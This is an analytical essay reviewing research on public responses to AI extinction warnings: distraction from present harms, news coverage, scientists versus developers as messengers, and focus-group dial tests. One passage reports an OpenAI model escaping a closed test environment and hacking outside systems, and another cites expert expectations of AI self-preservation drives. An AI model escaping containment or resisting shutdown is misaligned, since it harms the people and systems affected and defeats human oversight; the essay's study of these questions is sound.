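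However, singling out the impact question because it gave the most worrying answer is what preregistration exists to prevent. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 18 hypotheses for the February experiment, 27 for May and 24 for June, and measured 19 outcomes across the three. With that many tests, a few surprising results are to be expected. They documented the changes to their questions before each new round, so there is no reason to suspect that they reworded them to get a convenient answer. But because of these changes, no question about present harms appeared in all three experiments, and impact was tested only twice, with results in opposite directions.

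Adjusting for 69 hypotheses also makes it harder to declare that an effect exists. That is a sensible precaution when researchers hope to find an effect, but here the headline conclusion is that there is none, and the adjustment makes that conclusion easier to reach. The confidence intervals are a better guide because they show how large a fall in concern about present harms remains possible, regardless of how many other hypotheses the researchers tested.

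### What the headline experiments leave out

Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion about distraction on comparisons with the control group, which read nothing. In real life, an extinction story often takes the place of another story, such as one about biased hiring software. A critic might therefore object that extinction stories leave people less concerned about present harms than the stories they replace would have, even if they don't reduce concern compared with reading nothing. Researchers could test this by comparing the study's readers of extinction headlines with its readers of immediate-risk headlines.

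By February 2024, Americans, including those in the control group, had also lived through months of news about extinction warnings. If that coverage had already reduced their concern about present harms, five more headlines might not have reduced it much further. The questionnaire also asked every group to rate statements about existential risks. That may have brought extinction to mind for people who had read no headlines and narrowed the difference between the groups.

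Another difficulty is that rating scales let people score every problem highly without choosing between them. People widely agreed that human extinction in general was a top priority, for example, but Americans ranked it low when they had to weigh it against other issues. The distraction hypothesis is partly about this kind of competition. In February the extinction headlines raised perceived capability by 0.28 points for existential risks and by 0.18 for immediate risks, and in June by 0.25 and 0.12. Concern rose for both, and immediate risks stayed ahead, but their lead shrank by about a tenth of a point. A critic could call that a very mild form of distraction.

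None of this shows which warnings make people act. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nearer harms mobilise the public better, but that could be true even if extinction warnings don't reduce concern about present harms.

### What an article about AI's benefits or risks can do

A 2025 experiment in the journal Science Communication is a useful comparison because it shows how much a message about more ordinary harms can change people's views. The researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group read nothing else, a second group also read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, and a third also read a 405-word one about its risks.

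The articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. The positive one described personalised teaching, for example, while the negative one warned that students might stop learning to write and might spend more time with devices than with teachers. The experiment was about AI's effects on everyday life, not catastrophe, so it didn't test extinction warnings.

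Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate AI's future impact on five areas of life. Compared with the control group, the positive article improved the average rating by 0.40 points, and the negative article worsened it by 0.80. The negative article also reduced support for developing AI further by 0.67 points and raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by 0.21. The positive article didn't reduce the perceived importance of regulation.

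The negative article also lowered trust in science's ability to solve problems by 0.22 points and increased agreement, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI applications. As in most of the headline results, greater concern about one topic seems to have raised concern about related topics instead of reducing it.

These large apparent effects may partly reflect which participants the researchers excluded. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this rule couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 for the positive article and 877 for the negative one. If the groups started at equal size, the article groups lost about a third of their members, and the people who remained may have differed from the control group before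 they read anything. The 1.20-point gap between the two article groups is a safer comparison because the same rule applied to both.

Even allowing for this, one article about everyday harms can probably raise concern by much more than a handful of extinction headlines could lower it. A change of 0.80 on a seven-point scale is about 13% of the scale's range, whereas the largest fall in perceived impact consistent with the June experiment, 0.18 on a ten-point scale, is 2%. The comparison is rough because the questions and samples differ, but the gap makes it more important to find out whether extinction stories push such articles out of the news.

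### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

The main objection to Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion is that they tested for distraction only in individual readers. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treat the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but note that extinction talk could still influence public agendas, funding, whose expertise counts and what regulators attend to. An online experiment on readers can't detect these effects. The objection also fits the critics' original argument, since Hanna and Bender addressed regulators as well as the public.

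A trade-off is more plausible in institutions than among survey respondents. A respondent can worry about extinction and deepfakes at the same time, but a foundation can't give the same dollar to two groups, and a legislative committee has a limited number of days for hearings. But if extinction warnings bring new money and hearings to AI, work on present harms could get more of both than before, even if its share of the total shrinks.

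In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divided the institutional argument into four claims: that extinction talk attracts hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for technology that doesn't exist yet. They concluded that these claims were largely unsupported. For example, investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Critics may not accept the paper as neutral, because one of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 pause letter.

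The best evidence on news coverage suggests that existential risks get much less attention than AI's other harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 online articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination, and only 7.2% covered existential risks. The share covering existential risks was higher in right-wing outlets (9.1%) than in left-wing ones (6.8%), but still far below the share covering societal risks. These findings count against the ethicists quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, who blame reporters as well as technology leaders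 for the distraction because reporters invite the predictions.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, reports a similar emphasis in a six-country sample, where socioeconomic and environmental harms also came first. The two samples cover the same period and come from the same news database, so the findings are not fully independent.

These figures are strong evidence that extinction hasn't taken over the news, but weaker evidence about whether it has displaced coverage of other risks. An article on page ten counts the same as one on the front page, and the researchers couldn't retrieve most of the articles on their list, often because of paywalls. An AI model sorted the articles, and in a check of 1,060 summaries it put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. That error rate matters a lot for a category as small as 7%. Existential risks also got nearly four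 times as much coverage as environmental risks, which got 1.9%, so someone who thinks the news neglects AI's energy and water use could cite the same data in support of the distraction hypothesis.

A stronger test would compare how many stories each outlet ran about bias or job losses before and after the May 2023 statement, adjusting for the overall growth in AI coverage. Researchers could also give editors a list of story pitches, include an extinction story for a random half of them, and see which pitches the editors drop.

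The evidence on funding is thin. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis of search data and grants suggesting that interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew after the extinction warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave Hanna's own institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. This makes a sudden collapse in support unlikely, but funders can take months to change course, and the second grant came only three months after the statement. The figures also don't show how much these groups would have received without the warnings.

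Critics have better examples from politics. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also cite a California bill on the most advanced AI models, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction.

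These examples show that extinction warnings reached politicians, but not that the warnings drew attention away from present harms. Up to the end of 2024, politicians talked about extinction but mostly legislated about other things. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), neither the European Union's AI Act nor the AI laws passed by other American states directly address the risk of human extinction.

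Federal proposals have since moved closer to what the critics feared. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes two that centre on catastrophic risk. A discussion draft from June 2026 would have the government license independent organisations to assess the most advanced models for such risks. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced that July, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. "Catastrophic" is broader than "extinction", and a bill on one problem doesn't necessarily block a bill on another. But if Congress passes only one major AI law in the next few years and it leaves out discrimination and labour, the critics will have a much stronger case than they had in 2023.

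*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of how American state policy bodies discuss AI, found that they covered its benefits in more depth than its risks. For government services, 83% discussed benefits and 58% discussed risks, and much of the discussion was about practical uses such as chatbots for public services. If these bodies pay too little attention to present harms, enthusiasm about AI is a more likely cause than fear of extinction.

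## Scientists as messengers about AI

Hoes and Gilardi varied the topic of their headlines but not the speaker. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied both. Their experiment was about AI's effect on the environment, not catastrophe, but it attributed the same claims about AI to two different messengers.

### The same text from a scientist or a news outlet

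The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific and kept 2,142 after removing people who rushed or didn't pay attention. They had randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups, each with about 430 people after the removals. Two groups read the good news that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more alongside energy-efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Two read the bad news that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland. The control group read nothing.

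Within each pair, the texts were the same apart from the source. For the good news, one group's text attributed the claims to "a recent scientific study" and the other's to "a recent news article". A later phrase repeated the source, and the attached link led to either a journal article or a news story.

Each combination of messenger and message had its own group. Comparing the scientist and news versions of the same text therefore shows the effect of the messenger, and comparing good and bad news from the same messenger shows the effect of the content. The design can also show whether scientists are more persuasive with bad news than with good. The good news was about buildings and the bad news was about AI in general, so the content comparison is slightly confounded by topic, but this doesn't affect the comparison between messengers.

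Content made a large difference. On a scale from −100 (AI will be bad for the environment) to 100 (it will be good), the control group averaged 8.5. The good news raised this by 20.5 points (roughly 0.36 standard deviations), and the bad news lowered it by 29.4 (roughly 0.52). The bad news also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, although the text was only about electricity. In February 2024, extinction headlines similarly raised concern about immediate risks too.

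Effects on policy support and purchases varied more. The bad news raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, only about 0.1 standard deviations. The good news raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points and moved people 11.2 points towards choosing an AI thermostat over an ordinary one. The bad news had no detectable effect on which appliances people preferred, but it lowered their expected use of chatbots by 9.3 points.

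The table shows how far each version moved people from the control group, in points on scales that run from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | Text | Scientist | News | Scientist minus news (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | Good news | +20.4 | +20.7 | −0.3 (−6.6 to 6.1) |
| AI is good for the environment | Bad news | −28.4 | −30.4 | +2.1 (−5.5 to 9.6) |
| Stricter regulation | Good news | −2.5 | −6.0 | +3.5 (−2.9 to 9.9) |
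| Stricter regulation | Bad news | +7.6 | +3.3 | +4.3 (−1.9 to 10.6) |
| Subsidies | Good news | +14.5 | +16.4 | −1.9 (−8.3 to 4.6) |
| Subsidies | Bad news | −4.5 | −8.1 | +3.7 (−3.3 to 10.7) |
| Preference for an AI thermostat | Good news | +15.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 (−0.6 to 16.8) |
| Preference for an AI thermostat | Bad news | +2.3 | +2.2 | +0.1 (−8.7 to 8.9) |

Brodeur and colleagues don't print the intervals in the last column, but their standard errors are enough to work them out approximately. The scientist and news effects are both measured against the same control group, so random error in that group cancels out when we subtract one effect from the other. If *a* and *b* are the standard errors of the two effects and *c* is the standard error when the two groups are combined:

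standard error of the gap ≈ √(2 × (a² + b² − 2c²))

For the first row, this is √(2 × (3.513² + 3.553² − 2 × 3.138²)), or about 3.25 points, which gives a margin of error of 6.4. The formula also reproduces the paper's p-value of 0.036 for a comparison involving fridges.

Averaged across the good and bad news, the scientist versions moved people's beliefs about the environment 1.2 points less in the intended direction than the news versions did, with an interval from 6.1 points less to 3.8 points more. The largest plausible advantage for scientists, at the top of that interval, is about 0.07 standard deviations. Simmonds and colleagues found an average expert advantage of 0.20 for health claims, so this experiment rules out an advantage of that size for beliefs about the environment.

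The experiment doesn't rule out that scientists are more persuasive than news outlets on regulation. Bad news about AI significantly raised support for regulating AI companies when it came from a scientist, but not when it came from a news outlet. Data Colada describes why it is a mistake to infer a difference from this pattern: a significant effect and a nonsignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. The gap between the two is 4.3 points, and the true gap could be zero or about 0.2 standard deviations. This is the experiment's closest comparison to a scientist warning the public about AI, but the sample was too small to settle it.

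The only significant difference between messengers was for fridges. Good news from scientists moved people 9 points further towards an AI fridge than good news from a news outlet. The experiment had 14 outcomes and two texts, which makes 28 comparisons, so we'd expect one or two to be significant by chance. The scientist version did better for all four appliances in the survey, which could mean scientists have a small effect on shopping. But someone who dislikes smart fridges probably dislikes smart washing machines too, so the four results are much weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be.

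### Why did the messenger matter so little?

The simplest explanation is that people respond to the message and don't much care about its source. There is some precedent in a 2019 experiment on household heating by Hafner, Elmes and Read, which Brodeur and colleagues cite. Four messengers who varied in knowledge and trustworthiness did about equally well, while the framing of the message made a substantial difference.

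But the scientist and news versions may have been too similar for a difference to show up, because readers of both may have been trusting scientists. Before reading anything, the control group did trust scientists more than news media, giving them average scores of 74 and 47 out of 100. The news version, however, contained the same technical estimates, such as an extra 85 to 134 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and few readers would think a journalist had worked those out. Brodeur and colleagues themselves describe the comparison as one between scientists reporting their findings and news media reporting on scientists' findings.

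Readers may also have barely noticed the source, which appeared in two short phrases in a paragraph of about 140 words. The researchers asked people whether the source was scientists, social media or news media, but the paper doesn't report the answers. It reports only a check on the content, which people clearly understood. On average, they rated the good-news text above +70 and the bad-news text below −70.

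Some participants may have noticed the source. When asked at the end to pick the two subjects the study had examined, those in the news groups chose "Media Bias" more often than those in the scientist groups. This is weak evidence, because the control group also chose it more often than the scientist groups, without having read about any source. The order of the questions is better evidence. Participants had to name the source before giving their own opinions, so even those who had skimmed the text had a reason to think about who was speaking. Inattention therefore probably isn't the whole explanation.

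That same order of questions may have exaggerated the effect of content. Readers said what the text claimed about AI's impact on the environment, then soon after gave their own view on the same scale. Some may have repeated their first answer to be consistent or to please the researchers. This would widen the gap between good and bad news but not the gap between messengers, so the results probably overstate how much more content mattered than the messenger.

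Brodeur and colleagues could test these explanations further with data they already have, for example by comparing the messengers only among people who correctly named the source. They also preregistered an analysis by trust in scientists and news media, but left it for future work. If the source matters at all, the gap between messengers should be largest among people who trust scientists much more than the news.

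For now, the experiment mainly shows that calling a claim scientific has little effect when the claim already sounds scientific. It does not show that the messenger is unimportant in general. Neither messenger had a name, a reputation or an employer, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a warning from Geoffrey Hinton or the head of an AI company.

Readers also have no benchmark for judging a warning that AI might permanently take control from humanity, whereas they can compare a figure for electricity use with Ireland's. If people rely more on the speaker when they can't judge the argument, messengers should matter more for warnings about extinction than they did for claims about electricity.

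But scientists who study AI may not benefit from the trust people place in scientists generally. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) used a national panel of American adults to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. This could hurt AI scientists as messengers, but it could also help them, because people who already suspect that AI research is causing harm may readily believe a researcher who admits it.

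### Telling people that scientists agree

A warning can also cite scientists as a group. A consensus message states that most experts in a field agree on a point, and researchers who study these messages often use the "gateway belief model". According to this model, the message first changes how much people think scientists agree, which changes what people believe themselves and then what they support. Climate researchers have done most of the work on the model, and they disagree about how well the evidence supports it.

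*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), by researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech and Stony Brook, applied the model to AI in two preregistered experiments. The messages led people to see more agreement among scientists. People who saw more agreement tended to have more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, and people with those beliefs and that hope tended to be more supportive of AI research and more willing to raise awareness. The researchers describe the messages' effect on support as indirect, through perceived agreement.

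An indirect effect is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of support between people who did and didn't see the message. Suppose a consensus message raises people's estimate of scientific agreement by 20 percentage points, and people who perceive 20 points more agreement score 0.3 points higher on support for AI research. Multiplying the message's effect on perceived agreement by the association between perceived agreement and support gives an indirect effect of 0.3 points.

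Only the first of those numbers comes from random assignment. The second is a correlation, and the causation may run the other way, because people who are enthusiastic about AI may assume that scientists are too. If so, changing their estimate of scientific agreement would not change their support. The analysis could still produce a significant indirect effect of 0.3 even if average support were identical in the message and control groups.

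The chain in the AI experiments is longer than this because beliefs and hope come between perceived agreement and support, so more links are open to confounding despite random assignment. The first link, from the message to perceived agreement, is also the easiest to establish, because someone who has just read that most scientists agree can simply repeat it when asked how much scientists agree.

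The results also depended on how well people thought scientists could work together, which the researchers call collective scientific efficacy. The message worked more through favourable beliefs about AI among people who rated this low, and more through hope among those who rated it high. This makes some sense, because agreement among scientists is a better reason for hope if you think they can act on it. But this is a difference between two indirect effects, so all the problems above apply, and like any interaction it probably needs a much larger sample to estimate precisely.

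The researchers recommend telling people both that scientists agree and that they can work together effectively. A campaigner might adapt this by saying that scientists agree AI is dangerous and are able to make it safer. The experiments can't show whether that would work, because they tested messages in favour of AI research, and hope may play a very different role when the message is that the research could kill everyone.

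### Is there a consensus to report?

A consensus message also has to be true, and experts publicly disagree about extinction. Hundreds of people signed the May 2023 statement, many of them prominent, but a list of signatories doesn't show what proportion of experts agree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated.

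These answers are compatible, since a risk can be both overstated and worth worrying about. A campaigner and a sceptic could therefore each write an accurate consensus message, or something close to one, from the same survey. The experts also disagreed about the reasons for concern. About half (51%) expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, while 35% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly.

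Field found that the experts who were least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Field suggests that explaining these concepts better would help. That may be right, but worry could instead lead to familiarity, because people who worry about a danger tend to read about it.

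The percentages are rough. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied. Safety researchers made up 9% of respondents, and most of them came through a single AI safety fellowship. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. Recruiting more safety researchers would therefore produce a stronger apparent consensus, even if no expert's views changed.

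The apparent consensus also depends on the question asked. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts and lists as its first finding that many AI risks could have catastrophic outcomes. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "our survey suggests not", based on what more than 4,000 researchers told University College London about their worries. Both could be right, because an expert may think that AI could cause a catastrophe and still worry more about something else.

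It may also be getting harder to convince the public that experts agree. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) reported that millions of people had just discovered that leading AI researchers debate the odds of human extinction, with estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Someone who has seen that range has good reason to doubt a claim that experts agree. They might accept a narrower claim, such as that most experts think AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Nobody appears to have tested whether this narrower claim would persuade people.

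### Attributing one AI warning to several speakers

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given people the same warning of an AI catastrophe from different speakers. Some recent studies come close in some respects. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI, but it varied what people read, not who supposedly said it. Kestin and Soares had only one main speaker at Harvard.

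Field's survey also included an experiment that randomly assigned the experts to read a passage by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. Field included Russell's passage partly because he is a highly respected AI researcher. But each author's text was different, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of Russell's reputation.

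*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the closest match, an experiment from April 2026 on 635 Chinese adults. Participants spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a "visible" or "invisible" AI risk. The post was attributed to scientists, an AI company, the government, traditional media, a science influencer or an AI. Zhang measured how credible people found the post, how much they feared AI, and their trust in AI and in science before and after reading it.

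This design is suited to comparing scientists with AI companies, although the description of the dataset mentions neither extinction nor catastrophe, and there was no control group that saw no post. The bigger limitation is the sample, which is divided by six sources and two kinds of risk into 12 groups of about 53 people. Even with the two kinds of risk combined, each source has only about 106 readers, enough to reliably detect a gap of around 0.38 standard deviations or more. That is nearly twice the average expert advantage in the health studies. If scientists' advantage on AI is no larger than the 0.07 standard deviations that Brodeur and colleagues' results allow for environmental beliefs, an experiment would need about 3,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

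## Warnings from the people who build AI

Zhang's experiment on Chinese adults included an AI company among its sources, but it was too small to show whether people find a warning about AI more or less convincing when it comes from someone who builds AI. There are good reasons to predict either result.

### Why people might believe developers

People tend to trust speakers who argue against their own interests. Petty, Fleming and colleagues give the example of a politician speaking to environmentalists. The audience can attribute the politician's agreement to wanting votes, but if the politician disagrees with them, they tend to assume that the politician is telling the truth, reasoning that the arguments must have been strong enough to outweigh self-interest. Petty and colleagues cite experiments from 1966, 1978 and 1995 in which people found such speakers more trustworthy and their messages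 more valid.

In the 1966 experiments, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had either a criminal or a prosecutor argue that courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that courts should be weaker, but was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when arguing that they should be stronger. At first sight, an AI company's chief executive who says that AI could kill everyone resembles the criminal arguing for stronger courts, because both seem to be arguing against their own interests.

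Developers also know things that outsiders don't. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hubinger was in a position to know this, while an outside scientist might only suspect it. Axios compared such warnings to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

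Many of the people who give these warnings also seem to believe them. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in late 2024, points out that Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. He had no AI product to advertise then. He talked about extinction less as OpenAI grew, but he would probably have talked about it more if doing so were good for business.

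Most heads of the largest technology companies played down the danger. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. If extinction warnings were good advertising, we would expect more of these executives to give them.

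This argument has a gap, because the companies sell different things. Apple and Amazon were making large profits long before ChatGPT and, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, don't depend on investors believing that AI will transform the world. Each company may therefore say whatever suits its own business, since warnings of catastrophe could help some and reassurance could help others.

### Why people might hear a sales pitch

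Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. AI companies need enormous investment, so they have to convince people that their technology is enormously powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than the ability to end civilisation. Serazio adds that if AI can do that, "it can surely handle some work emails". Coxon insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", but in Serazio's view the speaker's intentions don't matter much.

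Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* describes how these warnings could attract investors even if they frighten consumers, because calling AI dangerous suggests that only a few companies can build it safely. Most of the article's examples are about jobs and social disruption, not extinction. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, and that September Axios reported that an upcoming share sale could value the company at $2 trillion. We can't conclude from this that the warnings attracted investors, but they evidently didn't drive investors away.

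Listeners may also suspect that a company wants rules its rivals would struggle to meet. Critics quoted in *Experts don't trust tech CEOs on AI, survey shows* say the big AI companies support regulation to keep out new competitors. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in late July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China develop open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic keeps its own models closed, so a suspicious listener could think it was asking the government to hold back its competitors.

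The suspicion that AI companies warn about AI in order to get regulated doesn't fit their record very well. Obsolete notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules. But a company might want some rules and not others, and few members of the public know who lobbied against a state bill.

People who hear AI developers warn about AI may well remember the tobacco industry. Philip Morris ran a youth campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke", and *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* cites industry documents showing that companies designed such campaigns mainly as public relations. The advertisements avoided mentioning health consequences, and the companies tracked media coverage and their own image instead of whether fewer teenagers smoked. The Philip Morris advertisement was among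 the least effective that the Chinese study tested. Unlike Philip Morris, AI developers talk openly about the worst thing their product could do.

American courts later made tobacco companies run franker warnings. *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues, 2020) found that smokers who had seen these warnings were more likely to intend to quit, but found no link with attempts to quit. Even the link with intentions is hard to interpret, because smokers who already want to quit may be more likely to notice a warning. And because the companies were forced to run the warnings, the study doesn't show how people respond when a company volunteers bad news about its own product.

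### What listeners think the speaker stands to lose

Audiences take a developer's warning as an admission or as promotion depending on what they think the speaker has to lose. A criminal who argues for stronger courts is clearly arguing against his own interest. It is much harder to tell whether Amodei gains or loses when people believe that AI might kill them, because that belief might lead a customer to cancel a subscription and an investor to buy shares.

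Surprise also affects whether a warning persuades, and warnings from the heads of AI companies may no longer surprise people. In 2023 it was startling to hear them compare their product to nuclear war, but by 2026 they had been doing it for years.

Employees who quit most clearly sacrifice something to speak out. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies, so the resignation is a clearer case of speaking against self-interest than anything a serving chief executive has said, although a former employee may still own shares. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, and Axios reports that people widely treated Hubinger's post as either a terrible gaffe or calculated fear marketing ahead of the share sale. On either reading, Hubinger gets little credit for honesty. If researchers expect that reaction, some may keep quiet.

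Executives risk a political backlash. Several told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election, and in an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, only 26% viewed AI positively. People might find executives' warnings more believable if they knew about this fear, but the executives shared it privately.

The best available poll suggests that most Americans don't dismiss the warnings as advertising. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 26% thought AI leaders' warnings about this were a marketing stunt.

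Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* likewise describes founders who seem baffled when people take them at their word. That may be right, but the poll doesn't show that the leaders changed anyone's mind. News about AI systems misbehaving could have frightened people, or they could have been frightened before any executive spoke. People can also think a warning is sincere but wrong. The other 74% may include people who weren't sure what to make of the warnings.

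### The Engagious dial tests

The most direct evidence on developers as messengers comes from Engagious, a research firm that tests political messages. In July and August 2026 it ran focus groups that included dial tests, in which people listen to a script and turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software plots the average setting at each moment, and a moderator can then ask people why they turned the dial down at a particular sentence.

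This is a good way to find the weak parts of a speech. It is less useful for measuring persuasion, because people also turn the dial up for things they already believed or for a nicely phrased sentence.

Engagious held its first round of dial tests on 28 and 29 July and its second on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives didn't.

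For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a closed test environment and hacked into outside systems. It became known as the Hugging Face breach, after a company that hosts AI models. According to Engagious, including the incident had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm concluded that people needed an example of actual harm before catastrophic risks seemed plausible to them.

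Engagious removed the executives and added the incident at the same time, so its results don't show that AI executives are poor messengers, even for conservatives. The second script might have worked just as well if Altman had told the story. Replacing the executives with three professors might not have helped the first script, because "important people are worried" is a weak argument whoever the people are. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk.

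The change also altered OpenAI's role. Its chief executive warned of the danger in the first round, whereas one of its models had caused the harm in the second. People who distrust AI companies have little reason to accept the first message but good reason to accept the second, so their distrust could partly explain the improvement.

Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The new version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*. The firm also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't worked because users didn't think it applied to them. The new claim, that AI is dehumanising, scored much better. An audience that likes the start of a speech may be more generous towards the rest of it.

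The news changed too. Engagious says the full extent of the breach became public between the rounds, although *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had covered the breach in Fortune the day before the first round began. Most participants in the second round hadn't heard of the breach, so coverage of it probably doesn't explain much of the difference, but other AI news in those weeks could have made people more receptive.

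Engagious also did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the August participants may have been more worried about AI from the start. The report gives no group sizes or dial scores, but focus groups are usually small. With 20 conservatives in each round, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the second script beat the first by at least about 0.89 standard deviations, which is above the conventional threshold for a large effect.

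The comparison between liberals and conservatives in the first round is a little more reliable, because both heard the same script in the same week. But it still groups three very different men together, and a conservative who likes Musk and has never heard of Amodei might respond quite differently to a warning from each. Conservatives might also have rejected the argument no matter who made it.

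The dial tests give campaigners a reason not to rely too heavily on famous names. In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If that result holds in larger samples, campaigners may not need a warning from Altman to win support for rules on OpenAI.

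### How to test a developer's warning

Researchers have apparently not yet published a randomised test of a developer's warning of catastrophe. The May 2023 extinction statement would be ideal for one because both Hinton and Altman signed it (Popular Science, *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*), so researchers could truthfully attribute the same 22 words to either a scientist or an executive.

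Six groups would be enough to test the main explanations:

| Group | Text | Named speaker | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated topic | None | None |
| 2 | Extinction statement | None | Neutral |
| 3 | Extinction statement | AI scientist | Neutral |
| 4 | Extinction statement | AI executive | Neutral |
| 5 | Extinction statement | AI executive | Strict rules on AI could cost the company money |
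| 6 | Extinction statement | AI executive | Belief in AI's power could help the company attract investors |

Comparing groups 3 and 4 would show whether the executive is more or less persuasive than the scientist. Group 2 would show whether naming either one is more persuasive than naming no one, which the dial tests can't show. If speaking against their own interest makes executives believable, group 5 should be more persuaded than group 6. If people hear the warning as an advertisement regardless, the added sentence should make little difference.

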